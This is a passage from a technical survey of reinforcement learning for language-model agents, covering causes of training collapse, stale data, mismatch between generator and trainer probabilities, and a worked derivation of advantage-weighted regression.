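| GRPO | 62.4% | 57.7% | 83.9% | 50.0% |
| SAPO | 25.2% | 52.1% | 30.3% | 45.0% |
| CISPO | 54.4% | 54.7% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
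| GSPO | 78.6% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 51.3% |

GSPO clips whole outputs instead of single tokens. It computes one ratio for each output, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \rho_{i,t}\right)$$

If $s_i$ passes the limit in the direction of the update, the whole output drops out of the update. A single unusual token has little effect on $s_i$. For example, one ratio of 0.1 and 199 ratios of 1 give $s_i = 0.989$. But if every token's ratio has drifted to 0.99, $s_i$ is also 0.99, so GSPO needs a much tighter limit than 0.2 to detect a general shift. Rejecting outputs that have drifted makes GSPO more stable, but its updates remain biased because it uses the geometric mean of the ratios. The exact correction is their product, which is 0.13 for 200 tokens with a ratio of 0.99.

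ARLArena's code split every attempt into turns, so an "output" was one turn. GSPO's KL divergence and gradients stayed steady, and it clearly beat GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop, though not on Sokoban. Tightening GSPO's limit once raised success on ALFWorld by 3.4 points, but tightening it again lowered success by 9.9 points.

To find out what drove the collapse, Wang and colleagues sorted the tokens in SAPO's run by advantage and ratio. As the run collapsed, more and more tokens fell outside the usual clipping limits. Most of these came from failed attempts and had already become unlikely. Such turns also suddenly made up a larger share of the KL divergence from the reference model, while in stable runs the shares stayed balanced. High or low entropy made less difference.

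This pattern alone could be a symptom of collapse, so the researchers removed the suspected turns from the update. Their mask drops a turn if its advantage is negative and its tokens have on average become much less likely:

$$A_i < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})} > \delta$$

They compared the mask with a stronger KL penalty and with larger training batches, which mean fewer updates on each rollout.

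| Change | SAPO on ALFWorld | CISPO on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 54.4% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 48.1% | 38.5% |
| Larger training batches | 64.3% | 21.6% |
| Mask | 76.9% | 78.9% |

Both masked methods had steady gradients and reached about the same success rate as GSPO. This is good evidence that failed turns that were already unlikely caused the collapse in these runs. The other two remedies helped SAPO but harmed CISPO, so neither is a good general remedy.

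The study also compared two ways of averaging over tokens. Averaging within each turn first, as in the original GRPO formula, gives a token in a short turn more weight than one in a long turn. Switching to this from equal weight for every token raised success on ALFWorld from 62.4% to 72.6% but lowered the AIME score from 50.0% to 27.6%. Outputs on the maths problems vary much more in length, which may explain the difference. EMPG, which adjusts advantages according to the model's uncertainty, did better than GRPO on WebShop (64.3%) and worse on ALFWorld (57.9%).

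Wang and colleagues combined dynamic sampling with GSPO's clipping and GiGPO's turn-level advantages in a method called SAMPO. It was their best method on ALFWorld and reached 77.7% on WebShop and 88.9% on Sokoban. Its success rate rose steadily throughout training.

### What stale data costs

The same study varied how many groups of attempts the system collected before training on them. The size of each update stayed the same, so a larger collection meant more updates on data from an older policy. With 8, 16 and 32 groups per rollout, success on ALFWorld was 60.8%, 58.4% and 52.7%. On AIME, single-attempt accuracy fell from 27.0% in the freshest setting to 19.5% in the stalest. None of these runs used data more than one rollout old, so even moderate staleness reduced performance.

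Asynchronous collection can produce much older data. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems with a code interpreter over several turns. They compared average accuracy on six tests at the best checkpoint within 300 steps.

| Method | Answers without tools, 8B | Several turns with tools, 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
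| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Asynchronous, extreme ratios masked (M2PO) | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Asynchronous, stale attempts rejected (PACE) | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Staleness lowered scores by 5 points on single answers and 16 on the multi-turn task. The models differ, so the number of turns may not explain the whole gap. Comparing by steps also puts asynchronous training at a disadvantage because its steps are faster. In a timing test, each took 26 seconds, against 97 for the synchronous system.

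PACE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, separates two sources of staleness. An attempt ages while the agent is still working on it, and again while it waits in a queue for the learner. Waiting serves no purpose when the queue is already long. PACE sets a target length and rejects the surplus, so with 150 finished attempts and a target of 100, it aims to reject a third. It ranks attempts by

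$$K = K_{\text{wait}} + F\,K_{\text{gen}}$$

where $K_{\text{wait}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ count the updates that passed during waiting and generation. $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and is small if newer weights still give the early part of the attempt similar probabilities. Without this factor, the filter would tend to reject long attempts, which often come from harder problems. The factor added 2.1 points in both settings. Most of the gain on the multi-turn task came from simply rejecting old attempts.

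### When the generator and the trainer disagree

Data can be off-policy even when it comes from the newest weights. Most systems use one program to generate text and another to compute updates. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and computers round after each addition, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. A program's results can also depend on how many other requests it is handling. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are especially sensitive because a rounding difference can change which of the model's weights process a token.

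*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The generator began a sentence with "The problem states that", but the trainer, with identical weights, gave a colon and a blank line as the most likely continuation after "states". For most tokens, the generator's and trainer's probabilities are much closer, but nearly every batch contains a few large differences.

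To measure the effect on training, the paper introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. When a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained with ordinary generation software, its average reward on maths problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. These runs used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so clipping and reused data can't explain the difference.

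The paper also tested GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GRPO needs each token's old probability for its ratio, and a system can either recompute this probability with the trainer or use the value the generator recorded. With recomputed values, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. The KL divergence stayed flat for the first 700 steps because the system computed it from the trainer's probabilities alone. With recorded values, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it remained around 0.93.

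The recorded values describe the data correctly, but the update changes the trainer's version of the policy, while the agent acts with the generator's version. In the first ten steps of a separate test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

#### Correcting the ratio

The obvious remedy is to multiply each token's update by $k = p/q$, where $p$ is the trainer's probability and $q$ the generator's. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can backfire. They write the ratio as

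$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the log-odds that the two programs give the token. If $e^{\varepsilon} = 3$, a token with $p = 0.5$ gets a ratio of 2, while one with $p = 0.99$ gets 1.02. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged 7.07, but its square averaged 9.2 million because of a few extreme tokens. Most of these extremes shrink when multiplied by $1-p$. Even so, the theoretical bound on the error of the gradient was over twenty times as high with exact correction as with none.

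Developers therefore cap the ratio or drop tokens with extreme ratios. As the example suggests, a fixed cap mainly affects tokens the model was unsure about. Yu and colleagues instead cap $k$ at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which treats equal disagreements alike at every confidence level. Their method had the highest average score on five maths tests for all three mixture-of-experts models they trained.

Developers can also reduce the disagreement itself by using number formats with finer rounding, forcing both programs to use the same experts, or using routines that always add numbers in the same order. The last option slows generation.

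#### Numerical error and staleness need different corrections

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate rounding errors from outdated weights. Let $g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the direction that makes the sampled token more likely. For tokens that come from the generator's distribution $q$, the average update is

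$$\mathbb{E}_q[A\,g] = \mathbb{E}_q[A]\;\mathbb{E}_q[g] + \operatorname{Cov}_q(A, g)$$

$\mathbb{E}_q[g]$ is zero when the generator and the trainer assign the same probabilities, because no update can raise all probabilities at once. When their probabilities differ, $\mathbb{E}_q[g]$ points from the trainer's distribution toward the generator's. The first term then pulls the trainer toward the generator in situations where attempts do better than average and pushes it away where they do worse, regardless of which token was better. *Score centering* removes the first term by subtracting $\mathbb{E}_q[g]$ from $g$.

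Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% with a well-matched generator. Another generator used low-precision numbers, which enlarge rounding errors, and another kept its initial weights throughout training. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Correction | Low-precision generator | Stale generator |
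|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Rounding errors stayed at about 0.02 in log-probability per token, so a constant correction was enough. But staleness grows with every update, and any error it causes changes the weights, which makes the data more outdated and the next error larger. Under score centering, probabilities fell most for tokens with negative advantages, which also drove the collapse in ARLArena.

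Importance ratios interrupt this loop only while they stay close to one another. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below half the batch at step 11, and from then on the model moved away from the one trained on fresh data. By step 30, the KL divergence between them was 152 times its usual value between two runs on fresh data. Li and colleagues therefore send new weights to the generator whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch, which prevented the collapses that occurred with clipping alone.

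*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that mismatch grows along with gradient noise as the model changes, rather than being a fixed numerical error. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer. The Countdown runs lasted only 40 steps, so they can't rule out mismatch growing later. The VeXact runs avoided collapse without changing the learning rate, which shows that mismatch was necessary for those failures, but a lower learning rate might also have prevented them.

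### Failures that arise over many turns

Some causes of collapse appear only when the agent acts repeatedly. According to *Deep Research*, a survey of research agents (Shi, Chen et al., 2025), SimpleTIR traces collapse to *void turns*, which contain fragments, repetition or a premature ending. Tool replies look unlike the text the model first learned from, so the model sometimes produces a malformed turn, and later turns build on it. SimpleTIR excludes any attempt with a void turn from training.

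RAGEN describes an *echo trap*, in which the agent finds a safe phrasing that sometimes earns a reward and repeats it until its attempts are nearly identical. A reward given only at the end is the same whether the agent reasoned well or got lucky, so empty or invented reasoning can also spread. RAGEN's remedy is to keep only the tasks on which the agent's results are most uncertain. According to Shi and colleagues, this helps PPO more than GRPO, perhaps because a critic smooths the rewards. T²PO's rules against hesitation address similar behaviour.

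#### Broken tool calls

A model can also lose the ability to call tools while keeping the knowledge of how to use them. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a set of conversations that require several tools. They sorted the outputs into proper tool calls, proper replies to the user, text with stray formatting markers, and empty outputs.

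Early in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B kept tool calls and replies separate. Then fragments of tool-call markers began to appear in ordinary replies. Finally, the model produced almost nothing except a marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends its turn, because reinforcement learning had made both markers far too likely.

Hao and colleagues then tested the models on unfamiliar tools, once in the usual format for tool calls and once in a new one. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

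| Training | BFCL-V3 | New tools, usual format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 0% | 0% | 24.8% |
| Imitation | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with imitation and written critiques | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

After GRPO, the model failed completely in the usual format but did almost as well as before in the new one. The collapse had therefore damaged the model's ability to use the usual format much more than its underlying skill. Imitation had the opposite weakness, since it tied the model to the format of its examples.

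The most stable approach alternated reinforcement learning with imitating correct solutions to tasks the model had failed on every attempt. Adding written critiques of the attempts raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 20.0% to 25.8% but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's from 23.3% to 19.5%. The versions with and without critiques both still did worse on unfamiliar tools than the untrained Qwen2.5 model.

A round of imitation before GRPO can make collapse less likely, but it doesn't always prevent it. After imitation, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained smoothly and reached 17.3%, while Qwen3-1.7B improved at first but still collapsed to 0%. In ARLArena, the same kind of preparation clearly helped a larger Qwen3 model, though that model learned from its own attempts instead of outside solutions.

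#### Uneven turns

GRPO also crashed repeatedly in the Turn-PPO experiments. Li and colleagues tested three explanations on WebShop, using Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning. They first suspected that the policy had become too predictable because dividing by the standard deviation made the advantages swing widely. Removing the division didn't help, and the spread of rewards during training didn't fit this explanation. Removing the KL penalty had little effect. Using more tasks with fewer attempts at each only delayed the crash.

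They attributed the crash to GRPO's noisy group averages and its equal treatment of uneven turns, and concluded that declining entropy was not the main cause. PPO avoided the crash whether it estimated values per token or per turn.

This conclusion conflicts with RAGEN's account, in which entropy and the variety of rewards drop together before a collapse. The Turn-PPO test isn't decisive, because it removed one possible cause of falling entropy but didn't hold entropy constant. It shows that a common remedy for low entropy can fail. The evidence for uneven turns is also indirect. PPO replaces the group average with a critic, so its success could come from less noisy advantages in general. The version with turn-level values also clips whole turns, much as GSPO does, and it clipped far more often than the token-level version.

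The choice of model also matters. Without long reasoning, the same Qwen3-1.7B trained normally with GRPO and earned an average reward of 0.78 on WebShop. On Sokoban, GRPO crashed with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. But it reached 83.9% on Sokoban in ARLArena, which used a Qwen3-4B that had first learned from successful attempts and a reward that penalised malformed output. A method that crashes in one setup can therefore be stable in another, and a single comparison is weak evidence of which cause is most common.

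### Training the last turn first

In August 2026, Li and colleagues traced instability to poor credit assignment, policy drift during long attempts, and a mismatch between the text the model reads when it acts and the text used in training. They proposed RTPO (Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization) to try to remove all three causes. The mismatch arises because agent systems often shorten or summarise a long history before the model acts, while the trainer computes probabilities from the full history. The importance ratio then compares probabilities based on two different texts. RTPO avoids this by recording the exact text the model saw and training on it.

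It then works backward through an attempt. Suppose the shopping agent has completed eight turns. The system restores the shop to its state before turn 8, lets the agent finish the task several times from there, and updates the model by comparing the results. It then repeats this from the state before turn 7 with the updated model, and so on back to turn 1. As with other branching methods, the attempts being compared share a starting state. The continuations always come from the current policy, so the method needs no product of ratios.

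With Qwen3-8B and tools for calculation and web search, RTPO averaged 61.7% on eight maths and question-answering tests. SeeUPO, another method that trains turn by turn, averaged 57.7%, and GRPO averaged 53.7%. RTPO therefore gained 8.0 percentage points over GRPO and 4.0 over SeeUPO. The paper's headline figures are 21.5% and 10.8% because it divides these gains by the untrained model's score of 37.0%.

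A control experiment suggests that access to the full history mattered more than the training method. When every method used the full history during the rollout, RTPO's average on four maths tests rose from 53.4% to 79.1%, and SeeUPO's rose from 48.8% to 76.3%. ARPO, which branches from intermediate states, reached 78.2%, 0.9 points below RTPO. Two of the four tests have 30 questions each, so that gap may be due to chance.

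Fresh continuations seemed to help on long searches. Li and colleagues compared them with old continuations corrected with a capped product of ratios. Across three sets of search tasks, the agent correctly answered 64 of 403 questions with fresh continuations and 44 with old ones. On a fourth set, whose questions usually need shorter searches, it correctly answered 254 of 2,096 with fresh continuations and 261 with old ones.

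RTPO's proof that training converges assumes that the policies for later turns stay fixed while earlier ones change. A language model uses the same weights for every turn, so an update for turn 3 can change what the agent does on turn 8.

The method also needs many more turns. Sampling seven continuations from each turn of an eight-turn attempt brings the total to 260 turns, while eight complete attempts would take 64. The method works only where the environment can restore a saved state.

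## Advantage-weighted regression step by step

Many of the collapses in the last section involved importance ratios or negative advantages. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) trains the model to imitate recorded actions, weighting each in proportion to the exponential of its advantage. It uses no importance ratios, and its weights are never negative. Peng, Kumar and colleagues developed the method for simulated robots (*Advantage-Weighted Regression*, 2019), and other researchers later adapted it to language-model agents.

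### From limited improvement to weighted imitation

Let $\mu$ be the behaviour policy, which produced the data. AWR looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns as much more than $\mu$ as possible. The improvement is

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi,\ a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $d_\pi$ describes how often $\pi$ reaches each situation, and the advantage $A$ compares an action with what $\mu$ earns on average from the same situation.

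Measuring $d_\pi$ would take fresh attempts with every candidate policy. Peng and colleagues use $d_\mu$ instead, the situations in the recorded data. This is accurate only while $\pi$ stays close to $\mu$, so they limit the average KL divergence between the two. They then turn the limit into a price $\beta$ per unit of divergence. In each situation, the best policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

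At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing. The derivative $A(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-\beta$ must therefore be the same for every action, which gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

On the results page, the shopping agent opens one of three shirts, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose that opening the third leads to success 60% of the time and opening either of the others 22.5% of the time, so the page has a value of 0.3. The advantage is then +0.3 for the third shirt and −0.075 for each of the others. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential factors are 1.82 and 0.86, and the ideal policy opens the third shirt 35% of the time rather than 20%.

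A language model can't take on these probabilities directly, so training has to move its weights toward them. Peng and colleagues minimise the KL divergence from $\pi^*$ to the model. Since $\pi^*$ is just $\mu$ times a factor, this amounts to a weighted average over the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{R-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

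$R$ is the reward that followed the action. The formula is the ordinary imitation objective with a weight in front. If an action is a whole turn, all its tokens share the same weight. The formula leaves out the factor $1/Z(s)$, which doesn't affect the best policy for any one situation. But the network uses the same parameters for every situation, so without this factor, training gives more weight to situations where outcomes vary widely.

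The derivation assumes that $A$ is an action's average advantage, while the data usually contains one outcome per action. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the weights, because the averaging should happen inside the exponential. With rewards of 0 and 1, the effect is easy to calculate. An action that succeeds with probability $q$ gets an average weight proportional to

$$1+q\,\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

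This grows only linearly with $q$, however small $\beta$ is. The table shows how often the new policy would open the third shirt.

| $\beta$ | Ideal policy | Policy fitted to single outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 40% |

Fitting single outcomes can't raise the probability of choosing the third shirt above 40% in one round, because that shirt accounts for only 40% of all successes. A critic that accurately estimates each action's average outcome would remove this limit.

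With graded scores, weighting by single outcomes can also make AWR prefer a gamble. Suppose one product always earns partial credit of 0.6, while another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. At $\beta = 2$, the safe product gets slightly more weight. At $\beta = 0.5$, the gamble gets 26% more, although its average score is lower. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) notes that it's hard to tell good behaviour from lucky behaviour when the environment is random, and that value functions help because they estimate average outcomes.

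### The training loop

AWR alternates between collecting data and two supervised fits. In the robot experiments, one iteration went like this:

1. The current policy collects about 2,000 steps of experience. These go into a *replay buffer*, which holds the latest 50,000 steps and drops the oldest.
2. The value function learns to predict the rewards in the buffer by minimising the squared error, for 200 gradient steps.
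3. The policy learns to imitate the actions in the buffer, weighted by $\exp((R-V)/\beta)$, for 1,000 gradient steps.

Each gradient step uses 256 samples, so training uses each sample about five times per iteration. A sample stays in the buffer for 25 iterations and is used about 128 times in total. The CUA-Gym runs used each trajectory only once.

The buffer contains actions from many past versions of the policy, and AWR treats this mixture as $\mu$. It doesn't need a record of which version took an action or how probable the action was at the time. A single value function estimates the average reward across the versions. To reduce noise, Peng and colleagues calculate $R$ partly from the previous value function's predictions, much as PPO does with its setting $\lambda$. Using only the actual outcomes worked somewhat less well.

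Because $\mu$ is a mixture, old data can also pull the policy back toward earlier behavior. Suppose the current agent opens the third shirt 60% of the time, but the rate in the buffer is still 20%. At $\beta = 0.5$, fitting the agent fully to the weighted data would lower its rate to about a third. When Peng and colleagues varied the buffer from 5,000 to 500,000 steps, small buffers made training unstable, probably because the policy overfitted, while large ones made it steadier but sometimes slower.

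The exponential can produce huge weights, so the method caps them. The cap is 20 in these experiments, and with the paper's $\beta$ of 0.05, every advantage above 0.15 reaches it. Without the cap, an advantage of 0.75 would have a weight of 3.3 million. The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that works for a robot may not suit an agent with rewards of 0 and 1.

### One success in four attempts

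Suppose the agent tries four times to buy the red shirt and succeeds once. The value is 0.25, so the success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The effective sample size is $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of attempt $i$. It is 4 when all four attempts have equal weight and close to 1 when one attempt has nearly all the weight.

| $\beta$ | Weight of the success | Weight of each failure | Success's share of the total | Effective sample size |
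|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 35% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.48 | 0.61 | 71% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 1,808 | 0.08 | 99.99% | 1.0 |

At a very high $\beta$, the successful attempt's share of the total weight approaches 25%, and AWR simply imitates all the data. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model learns almost entirely from the successful attempt, including any pointless clicks it contains. Capping the weights at 20 would lower that attempt's share only to 98.8%. Unlike AWR, GRPO would also make the actions in the failed attempts less likely.

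The value function has no effect on these shares, since it divides all four weights by the same number. It does affect how weight is divided between tasks. For example, an agent might complete an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, with $\beta = 0.5$. Without a value function, every success has a weight of 7.39 and every failure 1, so the easy task gets about four times as much total weight as the hard one. With a value function, a success has a weight of 6.05 on the hard task and 1.22 on the easy one, and the two tasks get roughly equal total weight.

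*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) makes the totals exactly equal by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for that question, which gives the shares in the table. The method adds a separate penalty on wrong answers, because weighted imitation alone can't penalise them.

AWR also trains the model to imitate its failures on tasks that it never completes. Once the value function correctly predicts 0 for these tasks, every failure has an advantage of 0 and so gets a full weight of 1. With fresh data this does no harm on average, because imitating the model's own random choices doesn't favour any of them. With old data, it pulls the model back toward its earlier behaviour.

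### Reward-weighted regression and filtered behaviour cloning

AWR builds on *reward-weighted regression* (RWR), which Peters and Schaal (2007) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. They wanted robots to learn without trying random policies, which is unsafe on a physical machine. They generalised an earlier framework by Dayan and Hinton that treats reinforcement learning as a statistical fitting problem. In the version of RWR that Peng and colleagues tested, the weight is $\exp(R/\beta)$, it uses no value function, and the policy learns only from its own latest data.

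The table shows average total reward over five runs on simulated robots. SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) is a more complex off-policy method.

| Task | PPO | SAC | RWR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,920 | 9,297 | 1,400 | 9,136 |
| Walker2d | 2,617 | 5,805 | 406 | 5,813 |
| Humanoid | 695 | 8,048 | 509 | 4,996 |

AWR did far better than RWR, and the value function and replay buffer made the largest difference. AWR matched SAC on two of these tasks but did much worse on the humanoid, and it generally needed more experience. When trained only on fixed datasets, it did as well as or better than the policies that produced the data. The networks had only two small hidden layers, so these scores are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a language model.

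Filtered behaviour cloning replaces the smooth exponential with a hard threshold. With rewards of 0 and 1, AWR approaches filtered behaviour cloning as $\beta$ falls, if a cap or normalisation keeps the successes' weights equal. In the four-attempt example, $\beta = 0.05$ and a cap of 20 give the success about 3,000 times the weight of each failure.

The simpler method needs neither a value function nor a choice of $\beta$, but it treats a success on a trivial task the same as a rare success on a hard one, and it discards partial credit. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) trained models to ask clarifying questions in multi-turn conversations. Weighting each conversation by its reward worked better than imitating only the best ones, which they attribute to the information lost when a threshold is used.

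### Why the update is stable

For a single recorded action, AWR maximises $w\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ with a positive weight $w$. The logarithm of a probability can't exceed zero, so the objective has an upper bound. With a negative weight it would have no upper bound, which is why the penalties in the last section could grow without limit.

AWR also has no importance ratios to explode. Mukherjee and colleagues explain what replaces them. Let $u$ be the importance ratio of a whole trajectory, by which the exact off-policy objective multiplies its reward. Because $u \ge 1+\log u$, the following holds for any non-negative reward:

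$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[R\,(1+\log u)\big]$$

The right-hand side is reward-weighted imitation plus a constant. Raising it therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the average reward. (If AWR's weights take the place of $R$, the guarantee applies to the average weight instead of the average reward.)

The logarithm keeps extreme ratios from producing extreme values. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens that each become 1% more likely, $u$ is about 21,000, but $1+\log u$ is only 11. If each token becomes 1% less likely, $u$ is nearly zero, while $1+\log u$ is about −9. The objective therefore rises only a little when one success becomes much more likely but falls a lot when another becomes much less likely, so training pushes the model to keep reproducing every success in the data.

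The two sides are equal only when $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the same, and the bound loosens as $\pi$ moves away from $\mu$. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise describes supervised fine-tuning as a stable but loose lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Its method reweights the examples to tighten the bound and keeps the model close to its starting point.

AWR also uses old data differently from GRPO. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that the first gradient step of filtered behaviour cloning points in the same direction as REINFORCE. That step changes the policy, so REINFORCE would then need new attempts or a correction. Filtered behaviour cloning can keep training on the recorded attempts because its target is the behaviour policy's own successes. The same reasoning applies to AWR, whose target is a reweighted $\mu$. AWR's calculation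 remains correct with data from old policies, but its target may be worse than the current policy.

### What positive weights cost

AWR never directly lowers the probability of a failed action. The action becomes less likely only when better actions in the same situation become more likely, so the data must contain some. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the related point that removing failures from the data prevents them from ruining the model but keeps the policy closer to $\mu$, so the policy can improve less before it needs new attempts. Some methods related to AWR use a squared loss to learn from failures as well as successes.

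Suppose a results page appears only once in the data, and the agent opened the wrong shirt there. This failure has a weight of 0.61. The expression $0.61\log\pi$ is largest when $\pi = 1$, just as $4.48\log\pi$ is. A model that trains long enough on this example will therefore learn to open the wrong shirt every time it sees the page, and the weight affects only how quickly it learns this.

Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) prove in *Q-Value Weighted Regression* that if each recorded situation has only one action, AWR's best policy copies the data whatever the advantages were. They demonstrate this with a game in which the agent sees a row of $N$ bits and flips one at a time, earning +1 for turning a 0 into a 1 and −1 for the reverse. AWR's score began to fall at $N = 8$. With 20 to 30 bits, the same situation almost never recurred, and the agent struggled to turn even one 0 into a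 1.

Their alternative, QWR, trains a critic to score actions in each situation. It then samples several actions per situation from the recorded policy and weights them by the critic's scores, so better actions count more than worse ones in the same situation. QWR still did well at $N = 30$. However, it relies on the critic's scores for actions that nobody tried in that situation, and these scores can be wrong.

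#### A large comparison with policy gradients

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared AWR with other ways to turn a value function into a policy. They did 15,488 training runs on fixed datasets from eight simulated robot environments, using two kinds of value function in each. The main alternative, DDPG+BC, is a *behaviour-regularised policy gradient*. It changes the robot's action in the direction the critic predicts will raise the reward, while an imitation term keeps the action close to the data.

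DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings, even though Park and colleagues tuned both methods separately for each setting. The gap was widest on data from exploratory policies, which contained many poor actions. DDPG+BC scored 191 to AWR's 99 on one walking task, and 86 to 80 on a simulated kitchen task. AWR clearly led only on an image-based manipulation task, by 23 to 20. Park and colleagues advise against using AWR at all, for three reasons.

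AWR's actions always lie between those in the data. If a robot arm has pushed with forces of 2 and 3, AWR will choose a force in that range, while DDPG+BC can try 3.5 if the critic's estimate rises with force. DDPG+BC's advantage doesn't carry over directly to text, because there is no token halfway between "red" and "cotton", and a critic can't provide a direction in which to adjust a word. A language model can also combine familiar tokens into commands that the data doesn't contain. But AWR gives it no signal about whether those commands are any good, whereas a policy-gradient method with fresh attempts would try some and score them.

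Another reason is that a few large weights can dominate training. An action with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with $e^2$. On a small dataset, Park and colleagues found that AWR with a low $\beta$ overfitted severely. The problem depends only on the weights, so it applies to language models too. It may be worse for agents, which often have only a few successful attempts per task.

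Park and colleagues also point out that positive weights can turn AWR into plain imitation when situations rarely repeat, as Kozakowski and colleagues proved. The same problem arises with text, because an agent's situation includes its whole history, and two attempts rarely share one after the first few turns. The failure isn't specific to robots, since it also occurred in the bit-flipping game, where actions are discrete, as they are in text. In practice, a language model that makes only a few passes over the data may not memorise each history, and what it learns from one results page can affect its choices on similar pages. How much this helps would have to be tested on language models, because the robot experiments don't measure it.

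### What repeated rounds can achieve

Recent theory mostly concerns filtered behaviour cloning and weights equal to the reward, which are simpler to analyse than AWR's exponential weights. Russo proves that imitating successes is itself a form of limited policy improvement. It maximises the expected gain under a limit on the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of the distance between policies. The data sets the size of the limit. For a single decision, the relative gain is exactly

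$$\frac{V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}}}=\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of success rates}}{\text{mean success rate}}\right)^2$$

On the results page, the actions' success rates have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so the gain is 25%, from 0.3 to 0.375. The gain can never be negative, but it can be very small. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the agent chooses them equally often, one round raises its success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Many of an agent's decisions have similarly small effects. Since the gain equals the distance the policy has moved, developers can detect such slow progress by comparing the old and new models' probabilities, without running new attempts.

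The guarantee holds only with unlimited data and a perfect fit. It is easier to approach in plain text generation than in agent tasks, because copying the choices in a successful answer reproduces that answer. In a shop with random failures, some attempts succeed partly by luck, which the model can't copy. It may then reach situations that were uncommon among the successes, which weakens Russo's bound on how much an imperfect fit can reduce performance.

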